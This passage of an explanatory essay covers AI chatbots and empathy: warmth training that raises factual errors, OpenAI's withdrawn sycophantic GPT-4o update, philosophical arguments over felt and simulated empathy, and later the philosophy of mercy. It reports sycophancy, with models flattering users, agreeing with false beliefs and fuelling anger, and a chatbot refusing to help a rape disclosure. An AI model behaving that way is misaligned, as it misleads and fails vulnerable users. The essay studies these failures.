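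The tests differed in this way. Ibrahim and colleagues found the losses when models answered in their own words, and hardly any on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on medicine and common misconceptions, a format in which a model can't drift into agreeing with someone as it writes. Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily, with almost ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that Ibrahim and colleagues used for most of their models. The heavier training could have caused general damage that the lighter training did not.

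To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on four versions of the same conversations, with identical settings. One version would keep the original replies. The same language model would rewrite the other three in a neutral, a cold and a warm style. The neutral rewrite is needed because rewriting can change a reply even when the tone stays the same. These are the results to expect if only one explanation is right:

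| Replies used in training | If the shift in data is responsible | If warmth is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | More errors | Little change |
| Neutral rewrite | More errors | Little change |
| Cold rewrite | More errors | Little change |
| Warm rewrite | More errors, but no more than the others | More errors |

If both matter, errors would rise in all four versions, and most in the warm one. Neither team has run this test. The models would have to answer in their own words, with and without a sad remark or a false belief, and it would take several training runs to rule out chance.

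Both explanations are probably partly right. A shift in the data does not easily explain the cold models that kept their accuracy, and warmth cannot explain the damage done by unaltered replies. Experiments that use instructions instead of training also suggest that the data is not the only cause. In the 2025 version of their study, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed Qwen-32B to be warm, and its accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. But the same instruction made Llama-70B 4 points more accurate on plain questions. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a warm instruction raised the smaller Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning. The effect of warmth therefore depends on the model and the task.

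Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models pick up the connection from people, who often soften the truth or tell white lies to keep a friendship. A model trained to write like a close friend may learn that habit along with the friendly phrases. If so, developers could train it on examples of friends or therapists disagreeing kindly, as in the empathic reply about the antibiotics. Ibrahim and colleagues propose this remedy but did not test it.

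### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company considered this a safety problem because it could affect people's mental health and lead them to rely on the model emotionally.

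OpenAI had been trying to improve the model's default personality. Its first explanation, reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to replies. The woman with flu might well give a thumbs-up to a message saying she will be fine by Monday, and that rating would not reflect how the message affected her mother a week later.

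Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as an example of the same trade-off in a real product. It shows that changing a model's personality can have serious side effects, but it is weak evidence that warmth was to blame, since users may reward agreement in any tone. It also involved harms that tests of factual accuracy would miss. If a man is furious with his brother and the chatbot tells him he has every right to be, the reply may contain no factual error, even if he loses the relationship as a result.

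## Whether empathy has to be felt

Even if a chatbot's replies were always kind, accurate and free of flattery, some philosophers and psychologists would deny that it had empathy. Others would say its empathy was worth less than a person's, or that the chatbot deceived the people it comforted.

### The argument from feeling

The simplest objection to machine empathy is this:

1. Empathy requires feeling something in response to another person's feeling.
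2. Machines do not feel anything.
3. Therefore, machines cannot have empathy.

The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* gives a philosopher's definition of empathy, in which people who empathise must feel what it is like to have the other person's emotions in a specific situation. This definition supports the claim that empathy requires feeling.

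The example of a tired nurse casts doubt on the claim that empathy has to be felt. At the end of a double shift, she feels only exhaustion, but she sits with a man who is having an operation in the morning. He has asked three times about the anaesthetic, and she realises that he is afraid of not waking up. She tells him who will be watching over him and how, and looks in again before she goes home.

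If empathy has to be felt, the nurse showed the man none. Howcroft and colleagues point out that health care normally uses a looser standard, which an AI system could plausibly meet. Someone who thinks empathy must be felt can answer that the nurse was kind and perceptive without being empathic. That answer is consistent, but it makes empathy matter less, because the man got what he needed without it.

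Oberlander takes a stricter view in *Humanising robots*. A professor at the University of Edinburgh who built computer systems with simulated personalities, he observes that people criticise nurses and doctors who act compassionately without feeling anything, and even call them "robots". He asks how acting compassionately without feeling could be enough for a machine if it isn't enough for a human being. But people object mainly to inattention, as when a nurse works through a checklist and answers a patient's question about the anaesthetic three times without wondering why he keeps asking. Feeling may still matter indirectly, since a nurse who never felt anything for her patients might soon stop noticing such things.

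A better version of the premise requires only that the empathiser *can* feel. The tired nurse has been frightened herself, has felt for other patients, and would probably feel for this one after a night's sleep. This version counts her as empathic and still excludes a machine that has never felt anything. But it makes empathy depend on the empathiser's past, and its defenders need to explain why that past should matter to the patient.

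*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) gives the most detailed explanation. It describes clinical empathy as imagining what a moment feels like to a particular patient, guided by one's own emotions, and cites evidence of three medical benefits. Patients hint at what is wrong, for example by mentioning anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and tell the rest only when they sense that the doctor is responding to them. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and they trust doctors who seem genuinely worried when there is reason to worry. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when discussing their diagnosis coped better and sought treatment more actively.

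All three benefits depend on how the doctor comes across, so they do not show that the doctor has to feel anything. Montemayor and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the person giving empathy needs no particular conscious sensations. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that empathy is rooted in biological experience. They put more weight on attention and motivation. They argue that a doctor notices what matters to a patient because she wants to help, but a machine has no such aim, so it can "care" for someone only by accident.

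Even if a machine doesn't feel empathy, it seems wrong to call its helpfulness an accident. A chess program doesn't want to win, but nobody attributes its wins to luck. Similarly, a model trained on helpful replies may help people reliably. It may also fail in unusual cases, but tests can show how often, and such failures don't prove that empathic machines are impossible.

The claim that machines feel nothing is harder to establish than it looks. Asking them doesn't help, because their answers reflect how developers built them. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, report that the companion app Replika denied being able to experience emotions as a human would, while Google Assistant, asked whether it felt lonely, replied, "sometimes but I get through it". Describing how a machine produces its words doesn't show that it feels nothing, either. Landes and Everett,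 in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, call machine empathy fake because a chatbot produces its condolences by repeatedly predicting the next word, but one could also describe a grieving person's brain as cells passing signals to one another, and the person might still feel grief. The emotion representations inside Claude don't settle whether it feels anything.

This uncertainty does not make the two possibilities equally likely. Other people have bodies and brains like one's own, which is a good reason to believe that they feel. Chatbots learned to write about feelings from people who had them, so they would probably produce much the same sentences whether or not they felt anything. So nobody has good reason to believe that current chatbots feel, or to credit them with empathy in the sense that requires feeling. Montemayor and colleagues go further, arguing that even a conscious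 computer would lack the social and emotional motivation behind empathy, but they don't explain why nobody could ever build a computer that had it.

### The argument from cost

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, is more concerned with what makes empathy valuable. Perry is a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and her argument is roughly this:

1. People value empathy partly because it takes time and emotional effort that the giver could have spent on someone else, so it shows that the recipient matters.
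2. A chatbot gives up no time or emotional effort.
3. Therefore, a chatbot's empathy lacks part of the value of a person's.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) reply in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that a parent's empathy does not lose its value when the child fails to recognise it. Perry could agree, since the parent has still made the effort. They also cite research in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug a member of another social group. The people they hugged would hardly value the hugs less after learning of this belief. But a hug takes time and attention whatever the hugger believes about empathy, so this example does not involve empathy that requires nothing of the person giving it.

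Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine a personalised system that treats its user as more important than anyone else, to imitate the way people reserve their deepest sympathy for a few others. However, a company could run the same software for a million users, each of whom would supposedly matter more than all the rest.

Effort and sacrifice do not seem to be part of empathy itself. Some people feel for others easily, and nobody considers them less empathic than people who find it hard. But an ambitious employee may spend a whole evening on a condolence letter to the boss without caring about the boss's loss. Effort and sacrifice are better understood as evidence of sincerity, because people rarely give up much for someone who means nothing to them.

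*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that the recipient of a person's empathy can infer from it how close the two of them are and whether to expect support in future. In the conference talk *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) described experiments that varied the effort made by the person telling a story and the person responding. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

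A signal of care loses its value when it takes little effort to send. In a hypothetical case, a bereaved woman has 100 acquaintances, 20 of whom really care about her. Writing her a long personal letter once took an evening, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds.

| | Letters from the 20 who care | Letters from the other 80 | Chance that a letter's sender cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter takes an evening | 15 | 5 | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
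| Chatbot writes it in seconds | 18 | 54 | 18 ÷ 72 = 25% |

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that any one acquaintance cares about her. A letter from that person used to raise the chance to 75%, but now that AI can write such letters, it raises the chance only to 25%. Sincere letters have also become much weaker evidence of care, even when friends write every word themselves. This may be why people rate a message lower when they merely suspect that AI helped with it.

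If a sacrifice matters only as evidence that someone cares, other evidence could take its place. The woman can look at a chatbot's record to judge whether it will be available and considerate next month. In one respect it is more dependable than a friend, who may be asleep or abroad, although its maker may withdraw it. But a sacrifice sometimes matters for its own sake. When a friend cancels a holiday to stay with her, she learns that he cares, and she also has his company in a week he had meant to spend elsewhere. A chatbot cannot make this kind of sacrifice because it has no other plans to give up.

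### The argument from deception

Cuadra and colleagues avoid writing that chatbots "express" empathy, because the word implies that something inside is coming out. They write that chatbots "display" it, and warn that such displays can deceive and exploit people. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Words such as "my heart aches for you" tell the recipient that the sender feels something.
2. The chatbot's maker has no good reason to believe that it feels anything.
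3. It is wrong to tell people such things without good reason to believe them, especially if those people are vulnerable and one profits from their belief.
4. Therefore, companies should not build chatbots that express empathy.

Not every kind phrase claims that the speaker feels something. A caller who hears "I'm sorry to hear that" from a customer-service worker doesn't conclude that the worker is sad. More personal wording makes the claim more definite. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* therefore calls a reply "untruthful" if it seems to share the listener's experience, however well the system phrases it.

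Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, object even to less personal expressions of empathy. They argue that a system that feigns empathy is in effect pretending to be human, and that its sympathy gives people a false sense that their emotion is justified.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine removes the deception for a competent adult who understands this and takes "my heart aches" as a figure of speech. But the Elon University survey found that many people who know that they are using AI still believe that it cares about them. People can learn from a label that they are talking to a machine without learning what the machine lacks.

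Defenders of empathic AI compare it to fiction, since people become attached to television characters without believing they are real. This explains how someone can enjoy a chatbot's sympathy without believing that the chatbot feels it. Unlike a television character, however, a chatbot can address someone by name and ask about her father.

Some people cannot understand or remember being told that something is a machine. A person with dementia may take a robot pet for a real animal, feel less lonely because of it, and forget any explanation within the hour. Montemayor and colleagues see this as a conflict between respecting people and doing them good. They would prefer supervised visits from real pets, or AI that connects people with one another. When patients understand that they are using a machine, they accept something like a "smart journal" that helps people reflect on their feelings.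 They object to calling it empathy, because underfunded health systems might then teach patients to expect less from human carers.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine is honest, but it can also be unkind. Cuadra and colleagues typed "I was raped" five times into Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard refused to help every time, with replies such as "I'm not able to help with that, as I'm only a language model."

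*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) compares AI empathy with placebos, which raises the possibility that it could comfort people even when they are told it is simulated. Kaptchuk, whose sham acupuncture study separated a practitioner's warmth from the treatment, had already tested honest placebos in *Placebos without Deception* (2010). He and his colleagues gave patients with irritable bowel syndrome pills and told them the pills contained no medicine. After three weeks, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who got no pills. But the researchers also told patients that placebos can work through the mind's effect on the body. A chatbot's maker would need equally good evidence before promising that simulated sympathy helps people who know it is simulated.

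A more direct solution is to change the wording. "You looked after him for two years, mostly alone" shows understanding without mentioning the sender's feelings, so there is no false claim about them to disclose. This answers the deception argument for most purposes, although a warm voice or a human face could still mislead people.

Some critics think that a false impression matters even if the recipient never discovers it and never comes to harm. *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (2024), by Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues including Perry and Montemayor, takes up the general question. A well-known thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) supports the critics. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and he expected most people to refuse to connect themselves for life. They want to have friends,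 for example, and not just the experience of having them. The woman whose father died may likewise want somebody to actually care about her. But she would have to give up the rest of her life to connect to Nozick's machine, whereas she can still ring her sister after ten minutes with a chatbot.

Curry and Cercas Curry also object that chatbots, even honest ones, too readily soothe painful emotions that people need. If a manager passes over the best candidate because she is a woman, her anger may move her to write a letter of complaint, and a chatbot that calms her down removes that motive. A good friend would consider her character, and might encourage the anger if she rarely stood up for herself. The friend would be responsible for judging wrongly, but it is unclear who would be responsible if a chatbot did so. Curry and Cercas Curry accept that validating emotions may help in psychotherapy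 and education.

*Why care resists coding* is most critical of AI that replaces part of a clinician's contact with patients. AI may be compatible with ordinary care if it supports a clinician who remains responsible for what the patient hears.

### The case for empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, sets aside whether a machine's empathy is real and asks whether expressing it could do people good. Paul Bloom, the psychologist who wrote *Against Empathy*, is a co-author.

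Their case begins with the failings of human empathy. People get tired of empathising and avoid doing it for strangers. They feel more for members of their own ethnic, racial or religious group. They also break rules of fairness to help someone whose feelings they have imagined. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants who imagined how a sick child felt became more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

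A chatbot need not have these failings. It can respond as patiently to the hundredth message as to the first, and it has no family obligations. When Inzlicht and colleagues gave ChatGPT scenarios based on classic psychological experiments, it kept expressing empathy over time, did so equally for different groups, and would not give unfair priority to someone it had expressed empathy for.

People may also tell a machine things they would hide from a person who might judge them, which would make them easier to help. Cuadra and colleagues describe a study in which veterans reported more symptoms of conditions such as post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer that built rapport than on an anonymous form.

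Most importantly, the alternative to a chatbot is often nobody. The woman whose father died may have no one she is willing to wake at three in the morning. It would be odd to tell her to go without a reply because the only one available took no effort to send. If she knows what she is talking to and feels better for it the next day, the philosophical objections give her little reason to stop. The Therabot trial suggests that a chatbot can help, whether or not empathy is the reason. Tagesson and Stenseke add that machines might relieve human carers, who can become too exhausted to feel compassion.

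The evidence for impartiality is the weakest part of this case. Inzlicht and colleagues tested ChatGPT informally, and other systems have treated groups of people differently. Cuadra and colleagues describe Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that responded sympathetically to a user who mentioned being bullied. When the user mentioned being bullied for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Microsoft had designed it to avoid controversial subjects.

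Equal sympathy for everyone can be a fault too. Cuadra and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages from users with 65 different identities, and the models displayed empathy indiscriminately, including towards people with hateful ideologies such as Nazism. Those models are old, but the difficulty isn't specific to them. A lonely Nazi may need help, and a decent listener would respond to the loneliness without approving of the ideology. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves warn that unconditional empathy could encourage people who want to exploit others.

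The choice between a chatbot and nobody isn't always fixed, either. If a hospital buys a chatbot and then employs fewer night nurses, patients who once had a person to talk to will have only the chatbot. The argument is strongest where human care is missing for reasons the chatbot did not cause.

### Effects on people's own empathy

Even people who benefit from a chatbot might become worse at empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues compare this to the way satellite navigation may weaken drivers' ability to find their own way. People might leave comforting a friend to AI. They might also get used to a listener that never tires and find a husband's or sister's sympathy lacking by comparison.

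*Social Robots and Empathy* (Lanteigne, 2019) takes the worry furthest. A robot can suit its owner's every wish, so its owner never has to put up with bad moods or unfamiliar beliefs. Lanteigne argues that this will make other people seem unbearably complicated, leading to moral disgust and dehumanisation. Each step is possible, but she has no measurements of how using robots changes people's empathy. People also spend time with undemanding pets, and this doesn't generally make them despise other people.

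Some experimental evidence supports a narrower worry. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict of theirs with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a less flattering one. That is close to a loss of empathy for the other person. But the experiment tested flattery in a short exchange, so it doesn't show that the effect lasts or that a chatbot that asked how the other person felt would have the same effect. The four-week trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness did not measure empathy.

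There is also evidence that AI can help people express empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke cite a 2023 study by Ashish Sharma and colleagues, who gave volunteers on a peer-support platform an AI tool that suggested changes to their replies. The volunteers still decided what to send. Replies written with the tool scored about 20% higher for empathy than those of volunteers without it, and the gain was roughly twice as large among volunteers who found it hard to give support. However, the study measured replies written with the tool's help. To find out whether the volunteers had learned anything, researchers would have to test them again without it.

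Landes and Everett want to use AI for this kind of training. A model could play a frightened patient for a student nurse, or ask follow-up questions about something the student has written. They argue that empathy learned this way would be genuine even if the machine's was not, just as five dollars is worth five dollars wherever it came from. They think ordinary, undirected chatbot use is very unlikely to improve anyone's empathy. They warn that text leaves out faces and tone of voice, that students may learn to say the right things without meaning them, and that nobody yet knows the long-term effects of such training.

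### What depends on the definition

Some of these disputes disappear once people say what they mean by empathy, while others do not depend on the word at all.

| Claim | If empathy is only understanding | If it also requires shared feeling and concern |
|---|---|---|
| Current chatbots have empathy | True to some extent, and tests can measure how far | Nobody has good reason to believe it |
| Empathy is a good quality in a machine | Not necessarily, since a manipulative system could have it | More plausible, because concern aims at the recipient's good |
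| "My heart aches for you" misleads people who take it literally | True | True |
| A chatbot gives up nothing to comfort someone | True | True |
| A chatbot's reply can help someone | True | True, but the help would not show that it has empathy |

The argument from feeling therefore fails under the narrow definition and largely succeeds under the broad one. A company shouldn't use the narrow meaning to justify calling its product "empathic" while relying on customers to hear the broad one. The arguments from effort and deception hold under either definition, since they concern what an act of comfort shows and the claims it contains. The case for empathic AI also holds under either if its defenders base it on the good that replies do, not on calling them empathic.

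How much of empathy a system needs also depends on its job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, which has to help people, with therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling truly cared for seems to help patients get better. Some researchers argue that patients in those settings must perceive that the carer is genuinely motivated to help them. A company that sells a chatbot therapist may then make the treatment less effective by making clear to patients that it has no evidence that the system cares. But if it lets them believe the system does care, part of their recovery will depend on a claim that the company cannot support.

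## What mercy is, and whether it needs empathy

Mercy requires power over the person who receives it, but empathy does not. Anyone can feel for a prisoner, but only someone who could have treated him worse can show him mercy.

Philosophers disagree about mercy more than they usually do about everyday words. *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (Markosian, 2013) reports that what one philosopher considers an obvious case of mercy often strikes another as not mercy at all. It also discusses an older puzzle from Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian, who asked how God could be both just and merciful. Justice seems to mean giving people what they deserve, and mercy seems to mean treating them less harshly than that, so it seems nobody can do both at once.

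### Mercy and its neighbours

Suppose Ruth, a farmer, has lent her neighbour Tom £20,000 and may take his tractor if he does not repay her on time. Tom misses the deadline.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Choosing the less harmful of two ways of treating someone, for whatever reason | Ruth leaves the tractor because collecting it would cost more than it is worth |
| Equity | Departing from a general rule in order to do justice in a particular case | An arbitrator cancels Tom's late fee because he was unconscious in hospital on the day |
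| Forgiveness | Giving up resentment towards someone who has wronged you | Ruth stops being angry with Tom but still takes the tractor |
| Pardon | An official's decision to cancel a legal punishment | A president cancels Tom's prison sentence for an unrelated fraud |
| Compassion | Caring about someone's welfare and being moved to help | A friend with no say in the matter brings Tom's family food |
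| Mercy | Leniency towards someone in one's power, meant for that person's benefit | Ruth was going to take the tractor but leaves it so that Tom can bring in his harvest |

Equity is the easiest of these to confuse with mercy. Aristotle argued that lawmakers have to write general rules and cannot foresee every case, so when a rule gives a bad result, a judge should decide as the lawmakers would have if they had known the facts. But a rule can be too lenient as well as too harsh, so equity may call for more punishment, which mercy never does.

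Some writers use "mercy" much more broadly. The Catholic works of mercy include feeding the hungry and visiting the sick, and the philosopher John Kleinig defined mercy in 1969 as benevolence towards people in need, distress, debt or danger who have no claim to it. In that sense, the friend who brings food is merciful too. Most recent philosophers use the narrower sense.

### A gift that nobody is owed

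Adam Perry's *Mercy* is the most careful recent attempt to define the narrower sense. Perry is a law professor at Oxford, not the psychologist Perry who argued that empathy is valuable because it takes effort. He built up his definition in steps, which are described here as they appear in a 2017 draft that he revised heavily before *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published it.

Perry's main example is Sharanda Jones, whom a Texas court convicted in 1999 of conspiracy to distribute cocaine. It was her first offence and involved no violence, but the judge sentenced her to life in prison without parole. In 2015 President Obama cut her sentence to the 16 years she had already served, because he thought punishments like hers did not fit the crime. Such a decision is clemency in American law, and Perry asks whether it was mercy in the ordinary sense.

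Philosophers agree that a merciful person chooses a more lenient act over a harsher one, and that the choice must be free in some way. In Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, Portia tells Shylock that mercy "is not strain'd", meaning that nobody can force it. Philosophers disagree about what the choice must be free from.

The legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy argues in *Mercy and Legal Justice* (1986) that mercy has to be free from the demands of justice. It is a gift that nobody can be owed. A merciful person has a right, in justice, to be harsh and gives up that right, as a creditor does in cancelling a debt. A judge has no such right, because her job is to impose the just sentence. If she gives a shorter sentence to a defendant who was less to blame, she is only being just. By this definition, Obama did not show Jones mercy either, because she did not deserve to spend her life in prison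 and justice gave him no right to keep her there.

One of Perry's three objections is practical. People disagree bitterly about what offenders deserve, and under Murphy's definition they would have to agree on this before they could call anything merciful.

There is also a counterexample in which a pirate is about to make his captive walk the plank, but relents when the captive begs for his life. The pirate had no right to kill anyone, yet this looks like mercy. Markosian has a similar case in which a soldier holds a sword to a beaten enemy's throat, then lets him go. This seems merciful even if the enemy was forced to fight and did nothing to deserve death.

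The last objection comes from history. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, English law came to punish more than 300 offences with death, and the Crown used pardons to spare people for whom death was too severe. These pardons made the punishments more just, but people still called them acts of grace, and if Murphy is right, those people were confused.

The historical argument is the weakest of the three, because people who depend on a king have good reason to call their rights his gifts. Murphy's defenders can also respond to the pirate case by saying that "mercy" has a second sense, the forbearance of a conqueror, which has nothing to do with morality. But the captive and the debtor ask for much the same thing, so a definition that covers both is better if one can be found.

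In the 1980s, Scott Hestevold offered another answer to Anselm's puzzle, one that keeps mercy within justice. He suggested that an offence can deserve any one of several penalties, say five years in prison or ten, so a judge who picks five out of compassion is both just and merciful. Markosian replies that a thief might deserve exactly ten years, and a judge who gave her five out of pity would still be merciful.

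### Discretion and unchecked power

Lawyers may prefer to say that mercy is leniency that the law allows but does not require. Obama's decision counts as mercy on this view, because the president may grant or refuse a pardon.

Unfortunately, much ordinary judging also fits the definition. If the judge in Jones's case could have chosen any sentence from 16 years to life, and chose 16 because it was just, Perry says he would have been doing his job. A judge must consider certain things, such as whether the offender used a weapon or has shown remorse, and must ignore others, while the president may consider anything. The definition could therefore require freedom to choose the reasons as well as the result, which would exclude the judge and include the president.

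The pirate is still a problem, because the law forbids him to kill his captive. People can also show mercy where there is no law, and onlookers can recognise it without knowing what the law is. Markosian adds that if a state made all killing legal tomorrow, anyone whose compassion kept them from killing would suddenly be merciful.

Perry's own answer starts from the phrase "at someone's mercy". The captive is at the pirate's mercy because nobody can stop the pirate, whatever law and morality require. If the captive knew a secret that could ruin the pirate, he could force the pirate to spare him and would not be at his mercy, even if the pirate had every right to kill him. Someone is therefore at another person's mercy when no outside constraint on that person's choice is likely to work. A conscience is not an outside constraint, because it belongs to the person who has the power, and a law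 that nobody enforces is not likely to work.

This explains why defendants usually argue for a lighter sentence rather than beg for one. If the judge ignores a relevant fact, an appeal court can intervene, but a prisoner who wants a pardon has no one to appeal to if the president refuses. Minor officials can have the same kind of power. A health inspector who can overlook a violation or invent one has a restaurant owner at his mercy if she lacks the money or connections to complain.

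Sentencing judges may have more of this power than Perry allows. Markosian considers it an uncontroversial case of mercy when a judge who can give a thief five to ten years gives her five out of compassion. This is not mercy by Perry's definition, but his own test is whether the outside constraint works. If appeal courts rarely interfere with sentences inside the permitted range, the thief is partly at the judge's mercy.

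Unchecked power also has an obvious drawback, which Perry illustrates in *Pardons* with two French cases. In 2012 Jacqueline Sauvage shot her husband in the back after 47 years of abuse. French law allows self-defence only against an immediate threat, and he was sitting on the porch, so she was sentenced to ten years for murder. More than 400,000 people signed a petition, and President Hollande pardoned her. The same year Bernadette Dimet, whose husband had also abused her for many years, shot and killed him. She had meant only to wound him, which if anything made her case stronger, but Hollande did not pardon her. If the pardon corrected an injustice to Sauvage, Dimet suffered an injustice too. If it was a gift, Dimet had no right to it, but she could reasonably ask why Hollande gave it only to Sauvage.

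### Meaning well and changing one's mind

According to Perry, a merciful person must intend to lessen the harm to the other person, though this need not be the final aim. If a duelist has her sword at her opponent's throat but runs off because she remembers that she left the iron on at home, she spares him, but nobody would call that mercy. A governor who frees prisoners because the prisons are full does not intend to benefit them either, since he would be just as happy to move them elsewhere. But a man who cancels a debt to impress his daughter does intend to benefit the debtor, because that is how he hopes to impress her.

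Perry's last condition is that the merciful person overcomes an earlier motive to be harsh. He imagines parents whose son takes drugs, steals from them and sells their most treasured possessions. They help him whenever he is in trouble, and neither they nor their son ever doubt that they will. Perry calls this love rather than mercy, because the outcome was never in question.

The order of the motives matters too. Suppose you have promised to cook for a friend with a broken leg, and then learn that he has been saying unkind things about you. If you go anyway, despite your anger, Perry counts that as keeping a promise. Now suppose you hear about the remarks first and decide not to help, but later go because you think of him alone in the house with nothing to eat. Perry counts this as mercy, because you were going to be harsh and stopped yourself.

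The table shows which cases count as mercy at each stage of the argument. Each of the last two columns adds a condition to the column before it.

| Case | Giving up a right in justice | Legal discretion | Unchecked power | Intention to benefit | Overcoming harshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate spares a begging captive | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge chooses the lightest sentence because it is just | No | Yes | No | No | No |
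| President cuts an excessive sentence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Duellist runs home to the iron | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Parents always help their son | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The final definition excludes most pardons, because a president rarely has feelings about a prisoner before the request arrives. Perry considers pardons an institutional version of mercy. A judge decides to be harsh and a president reverses the decision, so two people do what a merciful person does alone. If a government is an agent that can change its mind, most pardons would be real mercy, but he thinks that premise is too controversial to assume.

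The last condition is the least convincing. Imagine two creditors with the same power over the same debtor. One rages for a week and prepares to evict him, then relents. The other never wants to hurt him. By this definition, only the first shows mercy, although most people would call the second more merciful. Perry can answer that a merciful act and a merciful person are different things, but the definition still oddly implies that the gentlest people perform hardly any merciful acts.

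George Rainbolt's rival definition requires only that someone treat another person less harshly than one would normally expect. The gentle creditor counts as merciful under this definition, since creditors normally want their money. Perry objects that it is unclear whose normal behaviour sets the standard, and this is a real difficulty. But the drama of mercy may come from what the debtor has reason to fear, and he can reasonably fear eviction whatever the creditor feels.

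### Mercy without fellow feeling

None of Perry's conditions mentions compassion. His main evidence that mercy doesn't require it is a story told by the medieval chronicler Jean Froissart. King Edward III of England besieged Calais in 1346, and the town held out much longer than anyone expected. When it surrendered, he agreed to spare it if six leading citizens gave themselves up. Six men walked out with nooses around their necks. The king, still furious, ordered their execution, but his wife, Queen Philippa, knelt and begged him to spare them for love of her, and he gave in. He acted out of care for his wife, not for the six men, yet people have remembered it ever since as an act of mercy.

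Markosian would disagree. He proposes a test called Mercy Court, in which the person who was spared judges the person who spared him. The defendant takes a truth serum, so he can't lie, and to win he must be able to say that he acted out of compassion for the person he spared. Markosian says that leniency for a third party's sake might be mercy towards the third party, but not towards the person spared. Edward would probably lose in Mercy Court, because he would have to tell the six men that he wanted them dead and spared them because his wife asked him to.

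It would still be natural for them to say that the king had shown them mercy for her sake, so Perry seems to be right about the word "mercy". But the story contains plenty of compassion, all of it Philippa's, and she had no power to spare anyone. It shows that a person can grant mercy without empathy, but that someone else may have to supply the empathy.

The scene may also have been a customary ritual of surrender, as the historian Jean-Marie Moeglin has argued. If so, Edward may have meant to spare the men from the start. In that case he had no harshness to overcome, so by Perry's own definition he showed them no mercy.

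The other case began in Tehran in 2004, when Majid Movahedi threw acid in Ameneh Bahrami's face and blinded her. She had repeatedly refused to marry him. Iranian law allowed her to demand retribution, and she asked the court to "inflict the same life that he inflicted on me". The judge ordered him blinded. In 2011, when Movahedi was already in hospital for the punishment, she called it off, explaining that the whole world seemed to be waiting to see what would happen. Perry finds no sign of compassion, love or pity in what she said, but observers in Iran and abroad praised her mercy.

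This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people do not list all their feelings when they explain a decision to reporters. Bahrami also knew better than anyone what it would be like for Movahedi to be blind, so even if she felt nothing for him, she understood what she was sparing him. Still, it would be strange to withdraw the praise on learning that she had felt no pity, which is enough for the argument.

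### Seneca against pity

The Roman philosopher Seneca thought that a merciful person was better off without pity. He wrote *On Clemency* in about 55 CE for the emperor Nero, who was still in his teens. It defines mercy in several ways, including restraint from vengeance by someone able to take it and a tendency towards mildness in punishing. Pity is a sadness at other people's misfortunes. Seneca considered it a weakness of mind, for roughly these reasons:

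1. Sadness disturbs the mind.
2. A disturbed mind is bad at judging a situation, finding useful remedies and weighing what is fair.
3. A wise person needs to do all of these in order to help.
4. Therefore, a wise person helps without pity.

Seneca writes that the wise man "will dry the tears of others, but will not mingle his own with them". The wise man gives to the poor, takes in the exile and frees the captive, all with a calm face. Seneca argues that people moved by pity look only at suffering and not at its cause, so they may want to release the worst criminals because those criminals weep. He compares pity to eyes that water at the sight of someone else's sore eyes.

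That comparison shows that Seneca objects to contagion (the watering eyes) and to personal distress (the helper too sad to think clearly). Peter Levine, who has translated the passage, suggests that Seneca's word for pity, *misericordia*, is close to the modern "sympathy", and that the calm goodwill Seneca recommends is close to "compassion". So Seneca rejects affective empathy but keeps empathic concern, and his wise man resembles the calm surgeon.

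Seneca's argument depends on the claim that sadness spoils judgment. The claim is true of strong sadness but doubtful for mild sadness. A ruler who felt a little sorrow might look more closely at a case that a calm one would sign off on without reading. But Seneca only needs to show that mercy is possible without shared feeling, and his examples do that.

Seneca supports Perry's view less than Perry believes. Perry argues that mercy means overcoming harshness, and cites Seneca's idea of restraint in support. That view fits an angry king who calms down, but not Seneca's wise man, who has no anger to overcome because nothing disturbs his mind.

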